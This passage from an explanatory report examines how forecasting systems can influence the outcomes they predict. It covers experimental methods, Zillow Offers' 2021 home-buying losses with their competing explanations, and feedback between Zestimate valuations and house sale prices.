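where s is the sum of the two groups' outcome rates, d is the difference between them, and 3.84 is the usual threshold for statistical significance. If a prediction of default raises the default rate from 5% to 10%, each group needs about 210 borrowers. A rise to 6% takes about 4,000, and a rise to 5.1% about 370,000. Even these numbers are optimistic. At size N the expected result only just reaches the threshold, so the test would miss a real effect about half the time. Catching it four times in five takes about twice as many cases.

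Gower-Winter and Krempl also tried the test on records from a Japanese online clothing shop that had placed recommended items at random on the left, centre or right of a page. They treated the position as the prediction and clicks as the outcome. In the full data for men, position had a small but statistically significant effect, but the test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000. The test can also miss an effect that raises the outcome for some people and lowers it for others, because it compares averages.

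Few lenders could assign interest rates at random, for legal and commercial reasons. A milder method is to add a small random number to each forecast. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues developed this method in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (2013) for systems too entangled with other software to switch off. Because the added number is unrelated to anything else, later predictions can correlate with it only if there is feedback. The same calculation works for outcomes such as sale prices.

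The precision depends on how large the added random numbers are compared with the natural variation in prices. If sale prices typically differ from expectations by $50,000 and the company adds numbers of around $5,000, the ratio is 10, and the standard error of b is 10/√n for n homes. With 10,000 homes it is 0.1, too large to measure a slope of 0.2 well. Reducing it to 0.02 takes 250,000 homes. Larger random numbers would also reduce it, but *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) notes that they make the forecasts in use worse. Wager and colleagues tested the method by adding simulated feedback to search-engine logs. The method recovered the shape of the simulated feedback, but the test did not measure any real feedback.

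A small experiment may also be a poor guide to full-scale use. Schmitt proved that random actions can be used to estimate b when the response is linear, and that the error shrinks as the data grow. But studies of share trading find that the price moves roughly with the square root of the order size, so an order 100 times as large moves the price only about 10 times as far. A slope measured on small orders would therefore greatly overstate the effect of large ones.

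### Slow effects and effects on neighbours

The measured effect also depends on when it is measured. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, studied 817 markets on Manifold, a website where people bet on future events with its own currency. In each market, they chose at random whether to use bets to raise the estimated probability by five percentage points, lower it by five or leave it alone. The 10-point gap between the raised and lowered markets shrank to about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Other news kept moving the prices, so the uncertainty was about three times as large at day 60 as after a week, and the true gap by then could have been from about 3 to 8 points.

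These markets were small, averaging 27 traders when the bets were placed, and markets with more traders were harder to move. In an earlier racetrack experiment that Rasooly and Rozzi describe, the effect of random bets, which the experimenter cancelled before the race, vanished within about 20 minutes. A system's measured effect on one market can therefore be a poor guide to its effect on another.

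In market experiments, a further problem is that the treatment may also affect the comparison group. Suppose a website charges half its sellers a higher fee, and ten bookings move from those sellers to the others. This opens a gap of 20 bookings between the two groups, although the website has lost none overall.

Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, measured this problem on Airbnb. They sorted similar listings into clusters. In a quarter of the clusters, they raised fees for randomly chosen listings. In the rest, they randomly chose whole clusters, so that a listing's closest competitors had the same fee. Using the first method, they estimated that the higher fee reduced bookings by 0.345 per listing over the experiment. At least a fifth of that estimate came from effects on other listings.

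Randomising whole clusters makes the estimate less precise, since there are fewer clusters than listings, and some customers still move between clusters. A platform can instead switch the entire market back and forth between the old and new systems. All listings are then under the same system at any one time, but the effect of one period can carry over into the next. Airbnb guests often search for days or weeks before they book, and house prices adjust even more slowly.

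### Using changes that nobody randomised

A company that cannot run an experiment can introduce a system in some cities before others. Suppose prices rise by 6% in the early cities and 4% in the rest over the same period. If prices would otherwise have risen equally, the system's effect is two percentage points. That assumption fails if the company launches first where it expects growth, but choosing the order of cities at random would restore it. A staggered launch can capture effects on neighbouring homes, but not effects that spread to the comparison cities, and it provides no comparison once the system is in every city.

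A sudden update to an algorithm can serve the same purpose, because it changes the valuations of many homes on one day while the homes stay the same. Researchers can use the update as an instrument, which is something that changes the forecast and can affect the outcome only through the forecast. If homes whose valuations rose by $10,000 then sell for $2,000 more than similar homes, b is 0.2. But a more accurate algorithm raises the valuations of homes that the old one undervalued, and those homes would have sold for more anyway. Researchers can check for this by testing whether the new valuations fit sales from before the update better than the old ones did. This problem matters for Zillow's Zestimates, which a later section covers.

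Regulators and other outsiders usually cannot change a company's system. *Causal Inference out of Control* (Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) showed that they may still be able to measure its effect if outside events keep shifting demand and the company's algorithm responds. Suppose an algorithm sets each week's price from that week's demand and the previous week's price. News that raised demand last week will still affect this week's price, while fresh news changes this week's demand. Over time, an analyst sees the same demand paired with different prices and can compare what happens next. This method requires unexpected events in at least two consecutive periods. It also assumes that only the most recent demand and price affect what comes next, an assumption that is more plausible for videos than for houses.

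### Telling an own effect from other explanations

A model that was accurate on past data and fails in use has not necessarily changed its own outcomes. At least five other explanations are possible, and several can be true at once. A claimed case should be checked against all of them:

- If there is an own effect, outcomes should respond when the company varies its forecasts or actions at random. Without an experiment, the best sign is a change that appears where and when the system acts and grows with the scale of its actions.
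- An outside change in the market, such as a rise in interest rates, affects outcomes regardless of the system. Similar markets where the system does not operate should then change by about as much. Software that detects distribution shift cannot separate this from an own effect, as Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, point out. Their alternative repeatedly switches the prediction given to each group of cases and checks whether the data shift in response. They have tested it only with simulated feedback, and when there was none it still raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs.
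- Adverse selection means that people accept an offer mainly when it errs in their favour. A home-buying company can lose money this way even if its valuations are right on average and its purchases do not move prices. Its valuations should then be accurate across all the homes that received offers, but too high for the homes whose owners accepted.
- Outcomes observed only for accepted cases give a distorted picture because of the company's own choices. A lender learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) describes the same difficulty in medicine, where a test result can decide whether a patient has the biopsy that would confirm it. A lender can measure the distortion by approving a small random sample of the applicants that its model would reject.
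- Gaming the inputs means changing the recorded information to get a better forecast without changing the outcome. For example, an applicant might borrow money from a relative just before a bank checks their balance. Information that applicants cannot alter should then predict repayment as well as it did before. If repayment has changed even among people whose records are accurate, gaming cannot be the whole explanation.
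- Staff overriding the model means that employees replaced its forecast or decision, for example by raising offers to win more homes. A company can check this if it saved both the original forecasts and the final decisions. If the original forecasts were accurate and the altered ones were too high, the loss came from the overrides. Higher offers can also push up local prices, however, so an override may itself produce an own effect.

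## Home-buying companies: price impact, adverse selection and plain error

In November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close Zillow Offers, which had used pricing software to buy thousands of homes for resale. It had paid more for many of them than it now expected to get back. Such losses can occur when a company's purchases push up the prices it is trying to predict, but also when it misjudges the market, when owners accept mainly the offers that are too high, or when managers override the model. The remedy depends on the cause, since better forecasts do little to stop a company's purchases from pushing up prices, and buying fewer homes does little to correct wrong forecasts.

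### How an iBuyer earns its margin

An iBuyer is a company that uses a pricing model to make quick cash offers for homes, then resells them. In *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020) studied iBuyers using property records from 2013 to 2018 in Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and Gwinnett County, near Atlanta. The records include more than 6,000 purchases and sales by Opendoor, Offerpad, Knock, Zillow and Redfin.

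Owners who listed a home in these markets waited about 91 days on average for a sale. An iBuyer makes an offer within hours, and owners accept a lower price for that speed. Buchak and colleagues found that, among homes with the same recorded features in the same zip code and quarter, iBuyers paid 3.6% less than other buyers and resold for 1.6% more than other sellers. On a home worth $250,000, an iBuyer would buy at about $241,000 and sell at about $254,000, a spread of roughly 5%.

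Sellers seem to have accepted iBuyers' low prices in exchange for a quick sale, rather than because their homes were worse. A noisy street or a poor layout would also have lowered the resale price, but iBuyers resold at a premium, even though they advertised fewer renovations than other sellers did.

iBuyers also charged sellers a fee of about 6.5% to 7.5%, slightly more than an ordinary agent's commission. The fee and the spread together had to pay for staff, loans, repairs and property taxes before the company made any profit.

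iBuyers resold about half of their homes within three months and three-quarters within six. An offer made today therefore depends on a price several months away. Suppose a home is worth $400,000 now, and repairing, holding and reselling it will cost $22,000 more than the fee brings in. If the model forecasts an 8% rise by the time of resale, the home should sell for $432,000, and the company can pay up to $410,000 without losing money. If prices rise by only 3%, the home sells for $412,000 and the company loses $20,000, about 5% of what it paid. It has lost money in a rising market.

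### The third quarter of 2021

Zillow started buying homes in 2018. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 and sold 3,032. Zillow (2021) reported $1.17 billion in revenue from these sales, more than six times as much as a year earlier. It also wrote down the value of its unsold homes by $304 million, because it had paid more for them than its latest estimates of their selling prices. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to take over.

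The home-buying division lost $422 million before tax that quarter, while the division that runs Zillow's websites earned $130 million. Zillow announced that it would close Zillow Offers and cut about 25% of its workforce. Its share price fell by 32% in two days. In an article for Columbia Business School, Tomasz Piskorski, one of Buchak's co-authors, puts Zillow's total losses from home buying at nearly $900 million.

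### Forecasts that missed in both directions

On that day's earnings call, Zillow (2021) said its forecasts were the main reason for the closure. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said the business had depended on predicting prices accurately three to six months ahead. The company had aimed to keep its average result per home within two percentage points of breaking even. Instead it made 5.76% in the second quarter and expected to lose between 5% and 7% in the fourth, before interest. On a $400,000 home, that is a change from a gain of about $23,000 to a loss of between $20,000 and $28,000.

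Allen Parker, Zillow's chief financial officer, explained that prices rose faster than the company had forecast in the first half of the year, so it sold its homes for more than planned. In the second half, he said, prices kept rising but much more slowly, and Zillow had already agreed to purchases that assumed faster growth.

Parker also said that Zillow had decided to buy homes faster because of its first-quarter results. But if those results were good partly because the forecasts had been too low, they were poor evidence that the forecasts worked. Zillow expanded shortly before its forecasts went from being too low to being too high.

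Zillow's errors became more expensive because it had overestimated how quickly it could expand and could not find enough workers to renovate the homes it had bought. It stopped making new purchases two weeks before the closure. Renovation delays add holding costs and lengthen the period over which a company must forecast prices. If a company sets its price assuming a sale in three months and the renovation takes three months longer, it is exposed to six months of price changes.

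Barton thought that Zillow could solve its forecasting problems in most markets, and its operating problems too. He objected to the amount of money at risk, because Zillow Offers would have had to grow to perhaps 10 or 20 times its size to be consistently profitable. At that size, an error of the same percentage would have endangered the whole company.

Neither executive mentioned Zillow's own effect on prices when explaining the losses. This is only weak evidence that Zillow had no effect, because a company may be unable to separate its own effect from the movement of the market without an experiment, and Zillow had little reason to raise the possibility with investors.

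### The lawsuit over Project Ketchup

Shareholders who sued Zillow in November 2021 put more of the blame on its managers. *Order* (2024), issued by the US District Court for the Western District of Washington, summarises their complaint in *Jaeger v. Zillow*. They alleged that Zillow Offers was falling behind its competitors by early 2021 and started a programme called Project Ketchup to catch up. Until then, an algorithm and human pricing analysts had set the offers. Under the programme, purchasing managers allegedly added "overlays" that raised the algorithm's prices by as much as 7%.

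According to the complaint, purchases then more than doubled in one quarter, while Zillow told investors that the growth came from better pricing models and strong demand. Zillow blamed its renovation backlog on a shortage of labour and supplies, but the investors alleged that many contractors had turned work down because Zillow had cut their pay and the amount of work in each job.

According to the complaint, Zillow overpaid for nearly 18,000 homes and took write-downs of up to $569 million as a result, or about $32,000 a home. An overlay of 7%, the alleged maximum, would add $28,000 to the price of a $400,000 home. If managers often went that high, overlays could have caused most of the loss even with an accurate model, but the court's summary gives no typical figure. Overlays also cannot explain why Zillow's homes earned more than planned in the second quarter.

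No court has decided whether these allegations are true. In August 2024 the district court allowed the case to go ahead on behalf of everyone who lost money on Zillow shares bought between 5 August and 2 November 2021. An appeals court upheld that ruling in September 2025, and the judge later set a trial for 13 September 2027, according to Real Estate News' *Heavy-hitters back Zillow’s SCOTUS petition in securities case* (2026). Zillow asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling, arguing among other things that press and analyst reports had described its forecasting difficulties seven times without moving its share price.

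The Supreme Court refused to hear Zillow's appeal on 5 October 2026 (Wolfe, 2026, *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*). Just over three weeks later, Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to end the case without admitting wrongdoing, subject to a judge's approval (Stempel, 2026, *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action*). If the judge approves the settlement, there will be no trial, and the public may never learn how far the managers' final offers departed from the algorithm's prices.

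### How an accurate model can lose money

A company can overpay for homes even if nobody alters its model's prices and the model is right on average. Suppose every home is worth $300,000, and the model is equally likely to offer $285,000 or $315,000 for each one. Owners know what their homes are worth, so they reject the low offers and accept the high ones. The company therefore loses $15,000 on every purchase. Its purchases have not affected the market, and every home is still worth $300,000.

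A test on past sales would not reveal this adverse selection, because the bias appears only among the homes that the company buys.

The company could lower every offer by $15,000. Its offers would then be $270,000 or $300,000, owners would accept only the higher one, and the company would break even before costs. To make a profit it would have to offer even less, and then no owner who knew the home's value and could wait would accept. An iBuyer therefore needs sellers who will take less in return for speed.

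Suppose 100 owners of homes worth $300,000 each ask a company for an offer, and its pricing model offers half of them $285,000 and half $315,000. Forty owners are in a hurry and accept whatever they get. Half of these 40 sell at each price, so the company's gains and losses on them cancel. The other 60 accept only $315,000, which 30 of them are offered. The company buys 70 homes and loses an average of about $6,400 on each. If only 10 of the 100 owners are in a hurry, it buys 55 homes and loses an average of about $12,300 on each. The model is equally accurate in both cases, but the average loss is larger in the second because fewer owners accept the low offers, which offset losses on the high ones.

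Defects missing from the model's data cause a similar problem. Suppose the company offers $300,000 for every home on a street, but half are damp and worth $290,000, while the rest are sound and worth $310,000. Owners of the damp homes sell to the company, and most owners of sound homes find another buyer. A lower offer reduces the loss on each damp home, but it also drives away the few owners of sound homes who would have accepted $300,000 to sell quickly, so damp homes make up a larger share of what the company buys.

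By Barton's figures, only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked Zillow for an offer ended up selling to it. Suppose the errors in Zillow's offers averaged zero and followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3% of a home's value. If the 10% who sold were the owners with the most generous offers, Zillow would have overpaid them by about 5.3% on average. With errors of that size, the true figure would be lower, because some people sell to an iBuyer for convenience, whatever the error in their offer.

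Adverse selection can also work across time, because owners accept more of a company's offers when its forecast for the whole market is too high than when it is too low. For example, a company might buy 1,000 homes in a quarter when its forecasts are 5% too low and 4,000 in a quarter when they are 5% too high. If each home is worth $400,000, the company gains $20 million on the first group and loses $80 million on the second, even though its average error over the two quarters is zero. Zillow's rush of purchases in the third quarter fits this pattern, although its decision to expand would also have raised the number.

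### Evidence of adverse selection

Buchak and colleagues looked for signs of adverse selection in the five markets they studied. Recorded features such as a house's size and age, together with local price trends, explained more than 80% of the variation in prices when iBuyers traded, but only 68% in other sales. Other buyers apparently used information that is hard to put into a model, such as the view or the state of the house next door, and the owner is likely to have that information too.

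They then used sales from 2006 to 2012, before iBuyers existed, to identify the kinds of home that a simple pricing model values badly. Even in cities where they were active, iBuyers later bought no homes from the quarter that was hardest to price. Among the homes they did buy, they earned the least on those that were hard to price. Adverse selection would produce both results, because owners have the greatest advantage over the buyer when the model is least accurate.

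Buchak and colleagues built a simulated housing market and adjusted it to match 2018 data. Owners in the simulation can list their homes or sell to an iBuyer, and some are more impatient than others. The researchers then varied the iBuyer's speed and accuracy to see how its share of home sales changed.

| Change to the simulated iBuyer | Share of home sales |
|---|---|
| No change | About 5% |
| Takes 10 days longer to close a purchase | Below 1% |
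| Takes 90 days to close a purchase | About 0% |
| Cannot tell sound homes from those with hidden defects | Just above 1% |
| Rents out its homes until it sells them | About 14% |

An iBuyer needs both speed and accuracy, but improving one tends to worsen the other. A longer inspection would uncover more defects, but it would drive away the impatient sellers who make up almost all of an iBuyer's customers. In his article for Columbia Business School, Piskorski reports that a valuation error of just above 5% of a home's value, or just over $20,000 on a $400,000 home, can make an iBuyer's market share collapse. In the most recent summary of their work, Buchak and colleagues suggest that dealers have long been more common in markets such as cars than in housing because cars are more alike and easier to price.

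The simulation also offers an explanation for Zillow's losses. When an ordinary listing sells within about 30 days, an iBuyer's speed is worth little, and few owners will accept a discount for it. In a simulated market this fast, the iBuyer's share falls almost to zero, and about 80% of the homes it buys as sound have hidden defects. In June 2021, the typical listing found a buyer in under 30 days in 67% of American metropolitan areas, up from 5% a year earlier. Buchak and colleagues argue that iBuyers should have bought fewer homes in these conditions. Other iBuyers appear to have done so late in 2021, while Zillow had kept expanding.

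This explanation is an inference from the simulation. The property records end in 2018, so they include none of the homes that Zillow wrote down. Adverse selection alone also does not easily explain why Zillow earned far more per home than it had aimed for in the second quarter of 2021. Rising prices probably hid the problem. A company that overpays by 5% still makes money if prices rise by 10% before it resells, and the loss appears only when growth slows.

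### Whether Zillow moved prices

Zillow's purchases could have affected local prices, because each one removed a home that another buyer might have wanted. Resales put homes back on the market, so any effect depended on how many more homes Zillow bought than it sold. In the third quarter of 2021, that difference was 6,648. The pressure reversed when Zillow closed the business and had to sell its remaining homes.

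A home-buying company can push up prices without losing money. If its buying raises prices by 1% and they stay there, it pays more for later purchases but also resells everything at the higher level. It loses money only if the increase fades before the company resells, or if its own sales push prices down.

A company's purchases can also distort its own pricing model, because these models learn from recent nearby sales, including the company's own. If a company makes 5% of the purchases in an area and overpays by 7%, the average recent price rises by 0.35%. The model then overvalues other homes, though only slightly unless the company makes a large share of the area's purchases.

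Few iBuyers bought a large share of the homes sold in a city. In 2018, all of them together bought about 6% of the homes sold in Phoenix, 4% in Las Vegas and Gwinnett County, and 2% in Orlando and Dallas. Their shares were higher in some neighbourhoods because they concentrated on fairly new homes that cost between $100,000 and $250,000. Price effects are therefore more plausible in those neighbourhoods than across a whole city.

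In the simulated market, the arrival of iBuyers raises house prices by 0.8% when they account for about 5% of sales. Prices rise because homes become easier to resell, and so more valuable to own, rather than because of a temporary burst of demand. This kind of increase lasts as long as iBuyers keep trading, so it would not in itself produce losses like Zillow's.

Buchak and colleagues tested the prediction on homes that sold more than once, excluding the iBuyers' own trades, and compared areas where iBuyers gained more or less market share. iBuyers may choose areas where prices are about to rise anyway, so the researchers used the physical features of the local housing stock before iBuyers arrived to predict where they would enter. Prices rose more where iBuyers had a larger share. The estimated coefficient was 1.4, with a standard error of 0.27, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the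 result.

The result supports a positive effect on prices, but it does not reliably measure the effect's size. The 2022 version of the paper presents its estimate of 1.4 as close to the simulation's figure of 1.6, which it obtains by dividing 0.8% by 4.88%, but that division gives 0.16. Taken literally, a coefficient of 1.4 means a 5% market share raises prices by about 7%, almost nine times as much as in the simulation. The method also assumes that the kinds of home iBuyers prefer would not have gained value faster for other reasons, but newer, cheaper homes might well have done so during the recovery of the 2010s.

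If the simulation's estimate of 0.8% is about right, Zillow's own effect on prices was a minor part of its troubles. Its result per home worsened by 11 to 13 percentage points between the second and fourth quarters of 2021. Even if the 0.8% increase had disappeared entirely before Zillow resold the homes, it would explain less than a tenth of that change. An effect of 7% would explain more than half, but a company buying in dozens of cities would need a large share of sales in most of them to produce it.

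A direct test would compare neighbourhoods where Zillow bought heavily in mid-2021 with similar ones where it bought little. If Zillow's buying and selling moved prices, they should have grown faster in the first group while it was buying, then more slowly while it was selling. Neither the company's statements nor the 2013–2018 records provide this comparison.

The evidence favours forecasting error as the main cause of Zillow's losses. Zillow failed to predict that price growth across the market would speed up and then slow down, which explains both the unexpected profit and the later loss. Adverse selection probably added to the losses, since Zillow was buying fast in a market where few owners needed an iBuyer. The alleged overlays could have mattered as much as forecasting error if managers used them widely. Zillow may also have moved prices itself, but nobody has shown that this contributed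 much to the losses, so Zillow Offers is a poor example of a forecast that failed because it influenced the market.

Other iBuyers seem to have had the same difficulty as Zillow, and not only in 2021. Redfin closed its home-buying programme in 2022. Opendoor, the largest iBuyer in the 2013–2018 records, stayed in the business, but Piskorski describes its net margins as persistently negative, generally between −5% and −15% of revenue. These margins reflect overheads such as staff and marketing, so they do not show how much Opendoor lost by overpaying, and he notes that young companies can take years to become profitable. Better software may not be enough to change this. In the simulated market, iBuyers with perfect technology would still handle only about 20% of home sales.

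## Published home valuations that influence sale prices

Zillow stopped buying homes after its losses in 2021, but it still publishes the Zestimate, which *Measuring the Machine* (2026) dates to 2006. Publishing an estimate does not itself add to demand for homes, so the Zestimate can influence prices only if sellers and buyers use it. The resulting sale prices then become data for later valuations, so an error in one home's valuation could spread to others.

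### How sale prices return to the model

Fu, Jin and Liu (2022) explain in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?* that Zillow's algorithm works much like a human appraiser. It finds similar homes that are for sale or recently sold and combines their prices into an estimate. An estate agent might use three to five such homes, while Zillow may use hundreds. The website displays the estimate with a range of likely prices.

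A seller can look up the home's Zestimate before choosing a listing price. Zillow then revises the Zestimate using the listing price, and buyers see both numbers when they make offers. After the sale, the sale price feeds into the Zestimates of comparable homes.

In March 2022 Zillow reported that its Zestimate had a median error of 1.9% for homes on the market and 6.9% for other homes. The first figure is lower largely because the algorithm uses the seller's listing price. The Zestimate's effect on sale prices can also make it look more accurate. If Zillow overvalues a home by $40,000 and the buyer pays $6,000 more as a result, the measured error falls to $34,000.

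### Using algorithm updates to measure the effect

A high Zestimate and a high sale price may both reflect a good home, so a correlation between them does not show that one causes the other. Yu (2020), in *Algorithmic Outputs as Information Source*, studied this problem with 120,482 sales from 2017 to 2019. According to Fu and colleagues, Yu found that higher Zestimates raised sale prices and that people relied on them more when other information was hard to process. Lu also found a positive effect on sale prices in papers from 2018 and 2019.

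Fu and colleagues object that earlier studies relied largely on Zillow's graphs of past Zestimates. Zillow redraws these graphs when it changes its algorithm, so they may not show what buyers saw at the time. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (Malik and Manzoor, 2023) gives the example of a Boston home whose valuation for 1 January 2020 rose from $122,000 to $148,000 after an update a month later.

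To avoid this problem, Fu and colleagues recorded the web pages of about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021. Their main sample contains 38,491 homes that owners put up for sale. They used Zillow's algorithm updates of April, June and October 2019 as instruments for the Zestimate.

Suppose the old algorithm undervalued garages, and an update raises the Zestimates of homes with garages by $10,000. If asking prices for those homes then rise by $7,000 relative to homes without garages, the change in Zestimates is the likely cause. This holds even if the new valuations are more accurate, because a garage was worth the same to buyers just before the update as just after it. Fu and colleagues made this comparison for dozens of recorded features at once.

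The method assumes that people did not change how they valued these features at the same time and in the same way as Zillow. The assumption would fail if, for example, Zillow gave more weight to gardens in June, just as buyers began to pay more for them. It is most likely to hold close to an update.

For each 1% rise in the Zestimate before listing, sellers raised their listing prices by 0.733%. In a narrower sample covering about a month on each side of an update, they raised them by 0.579%. A 1% rise in the Zestimate after listing raised the sale price by a further 0.081%, with the listing price held fixed.

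The sale-price estimate is much weaker than the listing-price estimate. It comes from 1,059 sales in Boston and Pittsburgh, because Texas does not require sellers to disclose sale prices, and it uses only the June and October updates. The data are consistent with anything from almost no effect to about 0.16%. Without the June update, the estimate falls to 0.054% and is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

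An earlier version of the paper, Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Interactions*, instead used as its instrument the valuations of comparable homes in other neighbourhoods that Zillow rarely displayed to the seller. The estimated effects were 0.66% for listing prices and 0.26% for sale prices. The listing-price effect is similar in both versions, but the sale-price effect is three times as large in the earlier version.

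### Following a 10% error

Suppose a home is worth $400,000 and its owner would normally ask for that amount, but the Zestimate is $440,000. At 0.733% for each 1%, the owner asks for about $429,300 instead. Fu and colleagues built a simulation from their estimates, and its rules give these results for the home:

| Figure | Excess over $400,000 |
|---|---|
| Zestimate before listing | $40,000 |
| Listing price | $29,300 |
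| Zestimate after listing | $56,600 |
| Sale price | $4,600 |

After a home is listed in the simulation, its Zestimate rises by 56.5% of the excess in the listing price, which adds to the existing error. The sale price then rises by 8.1% of the resulting error.

The last row may be much too low. The figure of 0.081% describes buyers who see different Zestimates but the same listing price, whereas here the listing price has risen too. A higher listing price may itself raise the sale price, for example because buyers start negotiating from it. Multiplying 0.733 by 0.081 would leave out this effect. The simulation also leaves it out, because there the listing price affects the sale price only through the revised Zestimate.

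In the same data, homes with a 1% higher listing price sold for 0.939% more. If the listing price caused all of that difference, the $29,300 would add another $27,500 to the sale price, and the home would sell for about $32,000 too much. But owners ask more for homes with advantages that the data omit, such as a new kitchen, so the true effect is probably smaller.

Malik and Manzoor measured the overall effect directly, without holding the listing price fixed. They used Zillow's updated algorithm to identify homes that Zillow had overvalued or undervalued when they were listed, then compared similar homes from the two groups. The groups' valuation errors differed by 14.2 percentage points and their sale prices by 2.2%, so sale prices shifted by about 15% of the valuation error. That would be $6,000 for the home above. The share ranged from roughly 10% for expensive homes to 50% for the cheapest.

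Malik and Manzoor found that listing prices differed by 1.4%, about a tenth of the difference in valuations. Fu and colleagues put that share at nearly three-quarters. Both teams used Zillow data from the same three cities, so the gap probably comes from their methods. The effect on listing prices is therefore less certain than either study's margin of error suggests.

### Why the simulated errors fade

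Fu and colleagues simulated 10,000 comparable homes and raised all their Zestimates by an average of 20%. Listing and sale prices jumped, then returned to normal after about 60 weekly rounds. The error faded because sellers and buyers passed only part of it on to the next homes' valuations.

In the example above, the listing price is $29,300 too high and the sale price $4,600 too high. If Zillow gives the two equal weight when it values comparable homes, those valuations are about $17,000 too high, or 42% of the original $40,000 error. After three such rounds, less than a tenth of the error remains. If the sale price is $32,000 too high instead, 77% of the error remains after each round, and it takes nine rounds to fall below a tenth. The error shrinks in both cases because the share that remains after each round is below 1, the same condition that makes repeated forecasts settle.

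This calculation assumes that Zillow has overvalued every comparable home by 10%. An error on a single home has much less influence because Zillow averages many prices. If one of 100 comparable homes sells for 10% too much, the average rises by only about 0.1%, and homes that sell for too little can offset that increase.

Averaging also spreads the error to more homes. Malik and Manzoor found that when a home sold for $10,000 more, the Zestimates of about 25 similar homes rose by at least $2,000 each. But most of those homes are not for sale. If three of them sell while the error lasts, and 15% of each $2,000 error carries into the sale price, the three prices will be $900 too high in total.

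Zillow also tends to hide a Zestimate that is far from the listing price. When Fu and colleagues added such a rule to the simulation, listing prices returned to normal faster.

### The test on the 2020 pandemic

To check the simulation against real prices, Fu and colleagues looked at homes already for sale when the US government declared a national emergency on 13 March 2020. Owners had set their listing prices before the shock, so a change in the ratio of sale price to listing price mainly reflected buyers' reactions. They adjusted this ratio for the features of each home and zip code and compared it with the 2019 ratio. They then sorted zip codes into those with unusually high and unusually low sale prices.

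If the Zestimate made such shocks last, the price gap between the two groups should have persisted or widened. Among homes listed in May and June 2020, sale prices were about 5% higher in the first group. For homes listed in July and August, the gap was 2.7% and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, and by the end of the year it had disappeared. The gap in listing prices peaked at about 5% in July and August and fell by almost half in the next two months.

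The result counts against a strong feedback loop but does not rule out a weaker one, because the margins of error are wide enough to include a lasting gap of a few percent. The test also cannot separate the effect of the Zestimate from other forces that close price gaps, such as buyers moving their search to cheaper areas.

### Malik and Manzoor's self-fulfilling valuation

Malik and Manzoor argue that feedback can do harm even if individual errors fade. In their model, people rely on a published valuation more when its reported error is small. But relying on it moves sale prices towards it, which makes the reported error smaller still. They assume that

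reliance = own error² / (own error² + reported error²),

where "own error" is the typical error people make when they value a home themselves. Reliance is the share of a valuation error that reaches the sale price, so it plays the role of the response slope b. The reported error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1 − reliance.

Suppose people's own error is $10,000 and the valuation's reported error is $20,000 before anyone uses it. Reliance starts at 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, which reduces the reported error to $16,000. Reliance then rises to 0.28, and the reported error falls to about $14,400. Reliance eventually settles at 0.5 and the reported error at $10,000, although the valuation's true error is still at least $18,700.

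If the reported error starts at about $14,000, reliance keeps rising until it reaches 1. Every home then sells for exactly its published valuation, so the reported error falls to zero whether or not that valuation is accurate. In the model, this is the only possible result whenever the reported error starts below twice people's own error, so a more accurate algorithm is more likely to become self-fulfilling.

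Some valuations are too high and others too low, so this does not imply a housing bubble. It also conflicts less with Fu and colleagues' findings than it appears to. Their simulation shows that one-off errors fade when people rely only partly on the Zestimate, and Malik and Manzoor agree. But Malik and Manzoor worry that reliance will grow because the public cannot see how large the errors are.

The measured reliance is only 15%, and there is little evidence for the mechanism. When Zillow updated its algorithm in June 2021, the average error fell from 4.4% to 3.4%, but the displayed range became wider. The old range may have been too narrow, as the model predicts, but Malik and Manzoor say that this does not confirm the model. In the first version of Fu and colleagues' paper, sellers followed the Zestimate slightly more closely when the displayed range was wide, which is evidence against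 the model. Fu and colleagues suggest that owners also find homes with wide ranges hard to value themselves.

Malik and Manzoor also show that a self-fulfilling valuation can leave cautious sellers worse off, since their sale price depends on whether the algorithm happens to value their home too high or too low. A more recent study by Fu and four other researchers, described in INFORMS's *New Research Finds Zillow’s Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes* (2025), found that the Zestimate makes the housing market more efficient. Lower-income neighbourhoods gained the most, even though valuations there are sometimes less accurate.

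### When errors might not fade

Averaging comparable sales protects a valuation from errors in individual prices only if there are enough sales and their errors are independent. With five sales instead of 100, one price that is 10% too high raises the average by 2% instead of 0.1%. Malik and Manzoor describe how a dozen inflated sales of similar-sized homes in one neighbourhood could lead to persistent overpricing there.

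People also rely on the Zestimate more where other information is scarce. In the first version of their paper, Fu and colleagues found that listing prices followed it more closely in Austin, where many sale prices are secret, and in neighbourhoods with varied housing. In both settings, the revised Zestimate also followed the listing price more closely, so the feedback was stronger in both directions. Sellers and buyers seemed to trust high Zestimates more than low ones, so errors are less likely to cancel out.

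The simulation tested a single error, but a flaw in the algorithm can add new error every round. If a flaw adds two percentage points each round and 42% of the existing error remains, the total settles at 2/(1 − 0.42), or about 3.4 percentage points. If 77% remains, the total settles at about 8.7 points.

One possible source of repeated error is that the winning buyer is often the one who values the home most. *Estimated Dynamic Equilibrium Model* (2026) argues that an algorithm trained on sale prices therefore overstates what a home is worth to a typical buyer, and could push later bids up. Sale prices need not rise, however, if buyers move their bids only part of the way towards the valuation. Suppose bids average $400,000, the highest is $420,000 and the algorithm learns to value the home at $420,000. If every buyer moves 15% of the way to that valuation, the average bid rises to $403,000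 but the highest stays the same. Prices would rise if buyers treated the valuation as a minimum and bid above it.

The loop would also strengthen if one valuation replaced several independent ones. A lender normally obtains its own valuation before approving a mortgage and may refuse to lend the full price of an overpriced home. If lenders used the Zestimate instead, they would approve loans based on the same error that had raised the price.

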